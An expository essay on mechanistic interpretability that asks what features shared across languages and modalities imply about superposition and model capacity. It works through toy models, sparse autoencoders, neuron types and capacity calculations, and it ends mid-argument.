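# What features shared across languages and modalities imply about superposition and model capacity

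## The capacity claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. A multimodal model also takes in images. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use in their computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Its researchers have found that a model often represents a concept in much the same way across languages, and sometimes across text and images. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic, text about the bridge activates this signal in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Pictures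 of the bridge also activate it.

A model can encounter the concept "dog" as the English word, the French word *chien*, or a photograph. It could store these as three unrelated joint features, "dog in English", "dog in French" and "dog in a photograph". Or it could store one shared feature, "dog", and mark the language and the medium separately, so that it represents *chien* as dog plus French plus text. Storing a combination as the sum of its parts is called composition. Composition saves no room for "dog" alone, because the markers take up room too. It can save room only when thousands of other concepts, such as "cat" and "bridge", use the same few markers.

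Joint storage also makes it easier for later neurons to respond to specific combinations of features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. If a layer has one neuron for every pair of shape and colour, a later neuron can pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. If the layer has separate neurons for shapes and for colours, no weighted sum of them can make that selection. Languages have many facts that depend on a combination in this way. For example, *chien* takes a masculine article, which depends on both the concept (dog) and the language (French).

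Researchers have made three claims in connection with the shared scheme. The first is that sharing saves capacity. For instance, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, hypothesise that limited capacity makes a model merge its separate encodings of "house", "casa" and "Haus". The second is that language and modality (text or image) have their own directions inside the model, separate from any content. The third is that superposition explains why some single neurons respond to many unrelated contents: the model stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to overlap.

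Each of the three could be true without the others, though together they seem to describe a model that is short of capacity. A model might share a "dog" feature across languages simply because what it learns about dogs from English text helps it with French text. Sharing would help in this way even if the model had capacity to spare.

### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "dog" or "this text is French". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more specific definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also leaves open whether "dog" is one feature or several, because a large enough model might well have a separate neuron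 for "dog in French".

Each state of a layer with *m* activations is a vector in an *m*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in this space, and the vector is a sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. In the classic example from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". A language direction encodes which language a text is in, and a modality direction encodes whether the input is text or an image, both regardless of content. Models that place pictures and captions in one space often keep them in separate regions, separated by what researchers call the modality gap.

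Detecting a language with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to the activations, isn't enough to show that language has a direction of its own. Suppose again that a layer has one neuron for each of Olah's coloured shapes and no separate feature for red. A probe will still detect red, because it can add up all the neurons for red shapes. It could likewise detect French in a layer that held only joint features.

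A neuron is one coordinate of a layer with an activation function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinate directions from all others. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the neurons are in the MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which apply a non-linear function to each position in the text). The residual stream, a vector to which every block adds its output, runs between the blocks. No coordinate of the residual stream is special. As Elhage and colleagues point out for word embeddings, one could transform the whole space, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Findings about neurons therefore concern the MLP blocks, whereas directions can be studied in any part of the network.

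### Superposition and interference

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are not all orthogonal (at right angles). Elhage and colleagues give an exact criterion using a matrix *W* whose columns are the feature directions. The entries of *WᵀW* measure how much each pair of directions overlaps, and the representation is in superposition if *WᵀW* has no inverse. This is always true when *W* has more columns than rows.

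Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the readout of another. One small network in "Toy Models of Superposition" arranges five features as a pentagon in a plane. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, its own readout is 1, each neighbour's is 0.31, and each of the other two is −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout first would also remove the false positives, but it would reduce the true reading to 0.69.

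How much of the plane does each feature get? *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) measures this as a fraction of a dimension, or feature dimensionality:

*Cᵢ* = (*Wᵢ* · *Wᵢ*)² / Σⱼ (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

The numerator grows with the length of the feature's own vector, and the denominator adds up the feature's overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature that the model does not represent counts as 0. Each of the pentagon's five corners scores 0.4, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The paper proves that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so superposition divides the available dimensions more finely without adding to them.

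Two facts make superposition useful. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with *n*. Most features are also rarely active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies sparsity and tolerance for small errors as the conditions superposition depends on, since features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. A feature's density is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and sparse features have low density. A "dog" feature is sparse, while a "this text is French" feature is active throughout every French document and so is fairly dense in a corpus with much French. "This text is French" and "this text is English" are almost never active on the same token, and the toy-model literature calls such features anticorrelated.

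Composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns, which makes it harder to explain both shared features and neurons that respond to unrelated features by one mechanism. In Olah's argument, four neurons that are each either on or off have sixteen patterns. They can represent four features that combine freely, or sixteen items that never combine, but not both. A model can mix the two strategies when only a few features are active at once, because many combinations then never occur and their patterns are free for other uses. A model that stores *chien* as dog plus French plus text can therefore still use superposition, but how much depends on how many features are typically active together.

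*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with synthetic data, but thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders

If features overlap, inspecting neurons one by one will not reveal them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary:

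**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *fᵢ*(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a constant, the **d**ᵢ are the directions in the dictionary, and *fᵢ*(**x**) is the non-negative strength of entry *i* on this input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty drives most of them to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such dictionaries on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The Golden Gate Bridge signal is an entry in a much larger dictionary, with about 34 million directions, that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of its entries were active on a token.

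Researchers usually call the entries features too, which is mostly harmless, but an entry is only an estimate of a feature, and the researcher chooses the number of entries. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 entries for the same 512 neurons. In the 34-million-entry dictionary, roughly 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The size of a dictionary therefore doesn't measure how many features the model stores, and a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons is not by itself evidence of superposition.

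A transcoder learns to imitate a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives the two targets as *f*(*x*) ≈ MLP(*x*) and *f*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and trace how one feature leads to another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports, for example, that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The imitation is imperfect. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder Ameisen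 and colleagues trained matched the original's next token on half of the test prompts, after they had removed the easiest cases.

### Three meanings of capacity

The claim that sharing saves capacity needs to specify which capacity. It may mean activation dimensions, the number of coordinates in a layer. Feature dimensionality measures each feature's share of these dimensions, and their number limits how many features a layer can hold with tolerable interference.

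Capacity may mean the neurons available for computation. Computing a feature, as opposed to holding it, takes non-linear steps, which neurons perform. Bricken and colleagues suspect that superposition also lets an MLP block do more non-linear work than its number of neurons suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compute absolute values in superposition, but they claim the result only for limited cases.

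Capacity may instead mean parameters, the weights that store everything the model has learned about turning inputs into features and features into outputs. Riemenschneider and Frank seem to mean this when they write of capacity constraints that prevent pure memorisation.

An argument about one of these kinds of capacity can fail for another. Suppose a model keeps three joint features for "dog". If the layer has many unused, almost orthogonal directions, having three features instead of one takes up little of its capacity in activation dimensions. It need not require many more neurons either, because a later neuron can take a weighted sum of the three and respond to any dog. But it does require more parameters, because the model must learn separately that each of the three is a dog and, if no layer merges them, must also learn three times that dogs bark. Sharing one feature could therefore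 save many parameters but almost no dimensions.

Dimensions, neurons and parameters are also hard to separate by experiment, because widening a model's layers adds dimensions and parameters, and usually neurons. If a wide model shares more or fewer features than a narrow one, we can't tell from that comparison alone which of the three caused the difference.

### Three kinds of neuron

Recordings from neurons are relevant to these claims only if we know what kind of neuron was recorded, and it is easy to get this wrong. A neuron that fires for "dog", *chien*, *Hund* and *perro* is a neuron for a shared feature, because a single property accounts for all the words that activate it, even though the list looks varied. Riemenschneider and Frank call such neurons cross-lingual concept neurons.

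Other neurons fire on text in a particular language, whatever its content. Riemenschneider and Frank credit Gurnee and colleagues (2023) with finding neurons that respond to French text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a small set of similar language features in the final layers, and intervening on them changes the language of the output. A language neuron may fire on a wide range of topics, but again one property, the text's language, explains when it fires.

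A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who tested that neuron only on Korean and English news articles might well take it for a Korean neuron, because the test inputs would be too narrow to show its other responses. A neuron that fired only for French text about dogs would not be polysemantic, since it would represent one joint feature. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that some neurons in vision models do respond to such conjunctions of concepts.

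Only polysemantic neurons count as evidence for superposition, and this evidence is limited because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes features, although there is no superposition in the model. This example has fewer neurons than features, but Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose argument *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model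 Works* (2024) summarises, argue that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are more neurons than features, because random starting weights make some features share a neuron and this overlap can survive training.

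## What toy models predict about languages and modalities

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so finding one in a language model is only weak evidence of superposition. It would help to know which features should overlap under superposition and which should stay separate. Toy models, small networks trained on artificial data, are useful here because researchers choose the features and so know all of them. Most later work starts from the model Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022.

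### The model and its loss

The input is a list **x** of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 − *S*. The network multiplies **x** by a matrix *W* to get a shorter list of *m* activations, and then tries to recover the original list:

**x′** = ReLU(*WᵀW***x** + **b**)

Column *Wᵢ* of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*, and **b** is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance *Iᵢ* of each feature:

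*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *Iᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

One of the first experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features, at right angles to each other, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap, beginning with those of the less important features.

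### Why overlap pays when features are sparse

For the network without a ReLU, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ *Iᵢ* (1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} *Iⱼ* (*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*)²

The first term shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second term, interference, grows with any overlap between directions, positive or negative. In a linear network with as many features as dimensions, adding another feature always raises the second term by at least as much as it lowers the first, so representing more features than dimensions never reduces the loss.

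To see what the ReLU changes, we can sort the inputs by how many features are active. When features are sparse, most inputs have one active feature or none. With 20 independent features of density 0.01, for example, only 1.7% of inputs have two or more. If exactly one feature is active, with strength 1, the loss is:

Σᵢ *Iᵢ* (1 − ReLU(‖*Wᵢ*‖² + *bᵢ*))² + Σ_{i≠j} *Iⱼ* ReLU(*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ* + *bⱼ*)²

When feature *i* is active and feature *j* is not, the correct output for *j* is 0. If the two directions point away from each other, the readout of *j* is negative and the ReLU turns it into exactly 0, so negative interference causes no error on these inputs. A negative bias also removes small false positives, as in the pentagon of the previous section. The bias lowers the readouts of active features too, but the network can correct this by lengthening its directions.

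Negative interference causes error only when both features are active, because each then subtracts from the other. The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with *W* = [1, −1], an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. Suppose each feature is independently on, with strength 1, with probability *p*, and is otherwise off. If only one is on, the network recovers both values correctly. If both are on, they cancel, the network outputs 0 for each, and the squared error is 2. The average loss is therefore 2*p*². Dropping one of the features instead gives an error of 1 whenever that feature is on, for an average loss of *p*. Leaving biases aside, the antipodal pair is better whenever *p* is below ½. At a density of *p* = 0.05, its loss is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature.

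The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a linear readout of two such features leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained, no matter how sparse they are.

The antipodal pair has loss only on inputs where both features are active. If the features are mutually exclusive, this never happens, so the pair has no loss at any density, which is why the example matters for languages.

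### Feature dimensionality and the phase change

Elhage and colleagues measure the space a feature gets by its dimensionality, which equals the fraction of a dimension defined in the previous section. Each feature in an antipodal pair overlaps one unit with itself and one with its partner, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near ½ over a wide range of sparsities. Individual features clustered at fractions that correspond to geometric figures: ¾ for a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an antipodal pair, ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅜ for a square antiprism.

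Features switch abruptly between having a dimension to themselves and sharing one, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a phase change. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the density of both features and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Each network could keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both as an antipodal pair. The best solution changed abruptly as density and importance varied. They confirmed by calculation that the losses of the different solutions cross, so a small change in sparsity or importance can change which one is best.

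In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case exactly. He found that when both features are dense and important, another solution appears in which they have nearly the same direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, ran the same model at a much larger scale, with 10,000 features of which 50 were active on average. In a narrow network, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all features were equally common and equally important. The narrow network still represented more features than it had dimensions. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature. That width grows roughly as *Ē* log(*n*/*Ē*),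 where *Ē* is the average number of active features and *n* is the total, so it depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the network has to store.

### Features that occur together and features that never do

The features discussed so far have been independent, but the features of real text are not. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated features, which were always active on the same inputs but with independent strengths. How the networks represented these features depended on how many dimensions were available.

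With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were at right angles. With three pairs there was no room for that, and the members of each pair were side by side. When the features were also dense, pairs collapsed. For a collapsed pair, the network kept one direction for the principal component, roughly the sum of the two features, and discarded their difference. No pairs collapsed at densities below about 0.05, one did between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three from about 0.25 upwards.

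Mutually exclusive features behaved in the opposite way. With two exclusive pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions and interfered only with each other. This is what we would expect from the calculation above, since an exclusive pair can share a dimension without loss.

These statistics also affect how consistently the same features overlap across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports on sets of ten networks representing six classes in two dimensions. The arrangements' average similarity across runs was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when they were all correlated. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. If languages impose strong correlations on features, the same features may also overlap fairly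 consistently across training runs of a language model.

Real text has a richer structure than isolated pairs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) gave the toy model the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common function words. Each feature was the presence of one word in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. They found that interference can be useful. The network could barely recover "Beatles" when it was the only active feature, but recovered it fairly well in real passages because the band members' surnames added to the word's readout. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

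In a network with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by topic and type, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training. Prieto and colleagues argue that this account fits real models better because related features tend to cluster in them. The main difference from the earlier result is that Elhage and colleagues treat placing correlated features side by side as a fallback when right angles are impossible, whereas in these networks it is the normal arrangement and an efficient way to store many words that predict one another.

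### Features of unequal density

In a toy model by Elhage and colleagues, more common features got more room. The model represented five features in two dimensions. When each had a density of 0.05, their directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was denser than the others, the other four directions moved away from it. When it was sparser, they moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times less dense than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs.

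Guo and colleagues found the same tendency among thousands of features with unequal frequencies. More frequent features were more likely to be represented and took up more space, and the rarest were the last to gain a direction as the network grew wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also gives features different frequencies, but it uses the toy model mainly to study how loss falls with model size.

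One small experiment gave the opposite result. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, an informal post, Jain (2024) trained networks with five features in two dimensions and unequal sparsity. When all five were equally important, the networks did not represent the densest features at all. A commenter, Jake Ward, suggested that features present on nearly every input could go into the bias, so that the network always predicts them. This makes sense for on-off features, because the best constant guess for a feature with density *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. Another commenter proposed that the networks dropped dense features because several sparser ones fit in the space one dense feature needs. Jain was not convinced by the bias explanation, since the effect appeared only when the importances were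 equal. When the densest features were also the most important, they got their own dimensions.

I would not conclude much from eight small networks per condition, but the exception is relevant. In a corpus that is 95% English, the feature "this text is English" is almost always on. A network could treat English as the default and have directions only for text that isn't English.

### When neurons become polysemantic

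None of the networks above has neurons in its hidden layer. The layer is linear, and one could rotate it without changing anything. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, so that **h** = ReLU(*W***x**) and **x′** = ReLU(*Wᵀ***h** + **b**). They trained this network with 10 features and 5 neurons, running it 1,000 times at each setting and keeping the run with the lowest loss. The number of neurons with a feature to themselves fell as the features became sparser:

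| Density of the features | Neurons with one feature | What the other neurons hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | nothing, as there are no others |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | three features in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | five features in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | six features in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | eight features in five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | all ten features, each on a pair of neurons |

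At the sparsest setting, the network recovers each feature from a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The activation of a single neuron therefore gives very little information about which feature is present.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a weakness of this network is that its hidden ReLU isn't useful, and training bypasses it where possible. Their networks that compute absolute values do need the ReLU, and they show a similar trend. With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron had a single feature at a density of 0.3, a few were slightly polysemantic at 0.1, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.001. At intermediate densities, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron would seem to have one meaning if we looked only at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

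*Toy Models of Superposition* applies this to languages once, in discussing the first MLP layer of a language model. That layer may have to distinguish "die" as an English, German, Dutch or Afrikaans word. Features like "die in Afrikaans" would be very sparse, so the paper expects the layer's neurons to be polysemantic and reports, from experience, that they are.

### Five predictions

Applying this to languages and modalities requires some guesses about the statistics of real features. A token of ordinary text is in one language, and an input token comes from either text or an image. Private contents, meaning those that exist only in one language or modality, are therefore mutually exclusive. French verb endings don't occur on the same token as Korean politeness markers, and a patch of fur texture doesn't occur on the same token as a closing bracket. A language direction is active throughout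 every text in that language, together with every concept the text mentions. These guesses lead to the following predictions.

1. Private contents of different languages should share neurons more often than equally sparse private contents of the same language do, because they never interfere on the same token. Text-only and image-only contents should share neurons for the same reason. It would count against this if, in a layer with many polysemantic neurons, pairs of contents from different languages were no more common than pairs from one language.

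2. Rare private contents should share neurons more than common ones do. If neurons for the commonest French verb endings were as polysemantic as neurons for the rarest, that would count against the prediction.

3. A language or modality direction should overlap very little with the directions of shared concepts. If the direction for French overlapped with "dog" or "bridge" as much as those two overlap with each other, this would be wrong.

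4. Language directions should point away from one another, since a text that is French is not also Korean. Right angles would suggest that they are not short of room, and positive overlaps would contradict the prediction.

5. When dimensions run short, the private contents of rare languages should disappear first. A narrow model that kept them as reliably as those of common languages would count against this.

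The third prediction depends on how often two features are active together. Suppose that French has a density of 0.3, "dog" and "bridge" each have a density of 0.0001, and all three are independent. French and "dog" are active together on 3 tokens in 100,000, while "dog" and "bridge" are active together on 1 in 100 million. An overlap between "dog" and French therefore causes interference 3,000 times as often as an overlap between "dog" and "bridge". The argument does not cover features that occur only in English, which could lie opposite the French direction without causing interference. It also does not cover a language so common that the bias can represent it.

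The third and fifth outcomes would be compatible with superposition but not specific to it. A network with plenty of spare dimensions would also keep its language direction separate from its concepts, and any network would learn the contents of rare languages less well because it trains on fewer examples. The first outcome is the most useful, because a network with enough neurons would not have to combine Korean politeness with French verbs. Even so, the comparison between pairs is the important evidence. A handful of mixed neurons would prove little, partly because, as Shi and colleagues note, rotating a set of orthogonal features away from the neurons makes the neurons polysemantic without any superposition.

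The fourth prediction is easy to test incorrectly. Researchers often estimate a language's direction by averaging the activations for that language and subtracting the overall average. This subtraction makes the directions point away from each other even if they started at right angles. With three languages, the cosine between any two goes from 0 to −½. A fair test has to leave the overall average in. Sparse autoencoders pose a smaller difficulty because their strengths are normally non-negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for artificial antipodal pairs, an ordinary dictionary needs a separate entry for each member of a pair, whereas one that allows negative strengths needs only one entry for both.

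Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to test the first prediction. These models divide their neurons into blocks called experts and use only a few experts on each token. Elhage and colleagues say that neurons specific to German need not be active on French text, and they expect mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition. If a model sent German and French to different experts, the features specific to each language would be less likely to share neurons.

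Elhage and colleagues think that superposition itself, and the mixture of polysemantic and single-feature neurons, will probably generalise to real networks. They are much less certain about the geometry, parts of which they call "too elegant to be true". The first, third and fourth predictions all draw on the geometry. The first also combines two separate results, one on mutually exclusive features in a network without hidden neurons and one on polysemantic neurons with independent features. A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so the neuron can't represent two features by itself as positive and negative values, as a linear dimension can. Other neurons would have to help tell the features apart.

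### Why the toy models do not predict that translations merge

The toy model does not predict that a model short of dimensions will merge "dog" and *chien*. When dimensions are scarce, the toy network merges features that are always active together, but "dog in English" and "dog in French" are almost never active on the same token. Taken literally, the toy model is more likely to represent them in opposite directions than in the same one, and it gives no reason to pair *chien* with "dog" rather than with any other English word.

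Many features in real text may also be too sparse to collapse. In the experiment with three correlated pairs, no pair collapsed below a density of about 0.05, and a word for an animal rarely makes up 5% of a text. The threshold would no doubt be different in a larger network, but in this experiment the sparse features stayed separate. McGrath's solution with two nearly identical directions also requires dense features.

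Exclusivity at a token may be too strict an assumption. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, lets a model carry content from earlier tokens forward, so "dog" and *chien* might both be active at a later position in a dictionary entry or a translated sentence. This is more plausible for modalities, because a model that answers a question about a photograph of a dog has to handle the image and the word together. Features that are often active together would count as correlated and might end up side by side. For languages, though, this would depend on text that mixes them, which is only a small part of most corpora.

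The results of Prieto and colleagues don't explain features shared across languages either. Their features count as occurring together if they appear anywhere in the same long passage, but a passage is still usually in one language. "Dog" appears with "leash" and "bark", and *chien* with *laisse* and *aboyer*. On this evidence, a network that groups words that occur together would put "dog" with other English words. Names and numerals that both languages use might weakly link the groups.

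When features are mutually exclusive and the toy network is short of capacity, it overlaps them or drops the rarest. Neither is the same as merging two translations into one feature. Exclusive features also take little capacity to store. If the scaling Guo and colleagues found carries over, features specific to a second language would add to the total number of features but hardly to the number active at once, so the network would need only a little more width.

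The toy model also takes its features as given. If the researcher lists "dog in English" and "dog in French" as separate features, the loss penalises the network for confusing them. If the researcher lists "dog" and "French" instead, the sharing is built in before training. The toy model can suggest how a network would arrange a concept and a language once it has separated them, but it can't explain why a network would separate them. It has no facts about dogs to learn, so it doesn't benefit from learning a fact once and using it in both languages.

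## How much room a shared direction saves, by calculation

The toy model can't explain why a network would merge "dog" with *chien*, but merging them might still save a language model room. The amount saved depends on whether one counts directions, dimensions, neurons or parameters. With ten languages, joint features need ten times as many directions as shared ones, but they may need only slightly more dimensions. Much of the extra room they take up is in neurons and parameters.

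### Composition and superposition use the same patterns

Olah's argument, made with four on-off neurons, applies to any number of them. A layer of *m* such neurons can represent either *m* features that can occur in any combination or 2ᵐ items that never occur together, although reading out the items requires a non-linear step.

People often credit "distributed representations" with both generalising to new combinations and storing more features than there are neurons. According to Olah, the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, so a network gets more of one by giving up some of the other.

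A layer that represents 10,000 concepts needs 10,000 bits if any combination of them can be active, because it has to distinguish 2^10,000 states. If exactly 100 concepts are active at a time, it needs about 803 bits, and if only one is active at a time, it needs 13.3 bits. A choice among ten languages adds 3.3 bits in each case, provided that the layer records the language only once.

Olah also discusses a mixed code, again from Thorpe, that represents green as the sum of two neurons and square as the sum of two others. The colours are in superposition with one another, and so are the shapes, but any colour can combine with any shape. A similar code would suit languages, because a network could represent them in superposition in a few dimensions of their own without interfering with the concepts.

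### Ten thousand concepts in ten languages

This example uses invented round numbers, and its arithmetic is not from a published source. In it, a layer has to represent 10,000 concepts in 10 languages. Each token activates 100 concepts, all in the same language. That count is not far from the number of active entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

For 10,000 concepts and 10 languages, a joint code has a separate direction for each concept in each language, or 100,000 directions. A composed code has one direction for each concept and one for each language, or 10,010. Sharing therefore cuts the number of directions by a factor of about 10, but may not cut the number of dimensions needed by the same factor.

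Suppose next that the toy model's method must read every feature without error. This method projects the activations onto the feature's own direction and applies a ReLU. Two features that can be active on the same token must then be at right angles, since any overlap would change a readout. Two features that are never active together may also point away from each other, as in an antipodal pair. At most 2*m* directions fit into *m* dimensions without a positive overlap between any two, so 100,000 joint features need at least 50,000 dimensions. One way to reach this minimum is to sort the languages into five pairs and give each pair 10,000 dimensions. If English and French form a pair, each English concept lies opposite a French one.

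The composed code needs 10,000 dimensions for the concepts. The languages are mutually exclusive, so they fit into five more dimensions as antipodal pairs, for a total of 10,005. The saving is now a factor of 5. With only two languages there is no saving, because the joint code needs 10,000 dimensions and the composed code needs 10,001.

Even the factor of 5 depends on reading each feature along the same direction it is written along. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a network can use different directions for the two. The reading direction for "dog" needs to be nearly orthogonal to the writing directions of other features, but the writing directions may be almost parallel to each other.

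In the example, the direction for "dog in French" is the sum of a dog part and a French part. A later neuron can detect "dog in French" by reading the dog part and subtracting a penalty for any language other than French. If the penalty is large enough, the ReLU outputs exactly zero for every other language.

Three dimensions are enough for the language parts if the languages lie on a circle in a plane that does not pass through the origin. Every point on a circle has a tangent line with all the other points on one side, so the penalty can be zero for French and positive for the rest. Later neurons can then read all 100,000 joint features exactly from 10,003 dimensions. But this layout is composition, so the joint features exist only in how later neurons read the layer, and a model can "have" them without dedicating any dimensions to them.

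### The saving when errors are tolerable or decoding is clever

None of the figures so far allows overlap between features that are active together. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero lists of numbers from few measurements, tells us what a layer could do if it allowed such overlap. To recover *k* active features out of *n*, it is enough to have about *k* ln(*n*/*k*) dimensions, up to a constant factor. For 100 active concepts, this gives 100 × ln(1,000), or about 691, for the joint code. The composed code has 101 active features, because the language counts as one, and needs about 464. The saving is a factor of 1.5, and it changes with the number of active concepts:

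| Concepts active per token | Joint code | Composed code | Joint divided by composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 17 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 92 | 75 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 691 | 464 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4,605 | 2,305 | 2.0 |

If only one concept is active at a time, the composed code needs more room than the joint code, because it uses two active features to express what the joint code expresses with one. This is a small example of the competition Olah describes, since nothing in the joint code then has to combine with anything else. The composed code does better as more concepts are active together, because they all share one language marker. The number of languages matters much less. With 7,000 languages and 100 active concepts, the estimates are 1,346 for the joint code and 518 for the composed code, a factor of 2.6.

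Most of the remaining gap arises because the formula wrongly counts the choice of language 100 times, once for each active concept. This accounts for 230 of the joint code's 691 dimensions (100 × ln 10). A decoder that used the fact that all 100 concepts are in the same language could test the ten languages one after another, looking for 100 active features among only 10,000 candidates each time. This would take about 461 dimensions, plus a few to tell the languages apart, which is almost the same as for the composed code. The two codes have to distinguish exactly the same states, and specifying one state takes about 807 bits either way.

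So in principle, sharing "dog" across ten languages might save hardly any dimensions. But the classical guarantee behind this argument requires a decoder that searches for the smallest set of feature strengths that would explain the activations, and a single layer of neurons cannot do that search.

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a linear readout needs. With *k* active features, up to *k* overlaps can add up in one readout, so each overlap has to be smaller than the tolerable error divided by *k*. Random directions have overlaps this small in about *k*² ln *n* dimensions. Garg and colleagues also prove that any arrangement needs at least a constant times (*k*²/ln *k*) × ln(*n*/*k*) dimensions, so none can do much better than random directions. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't improve the rate.

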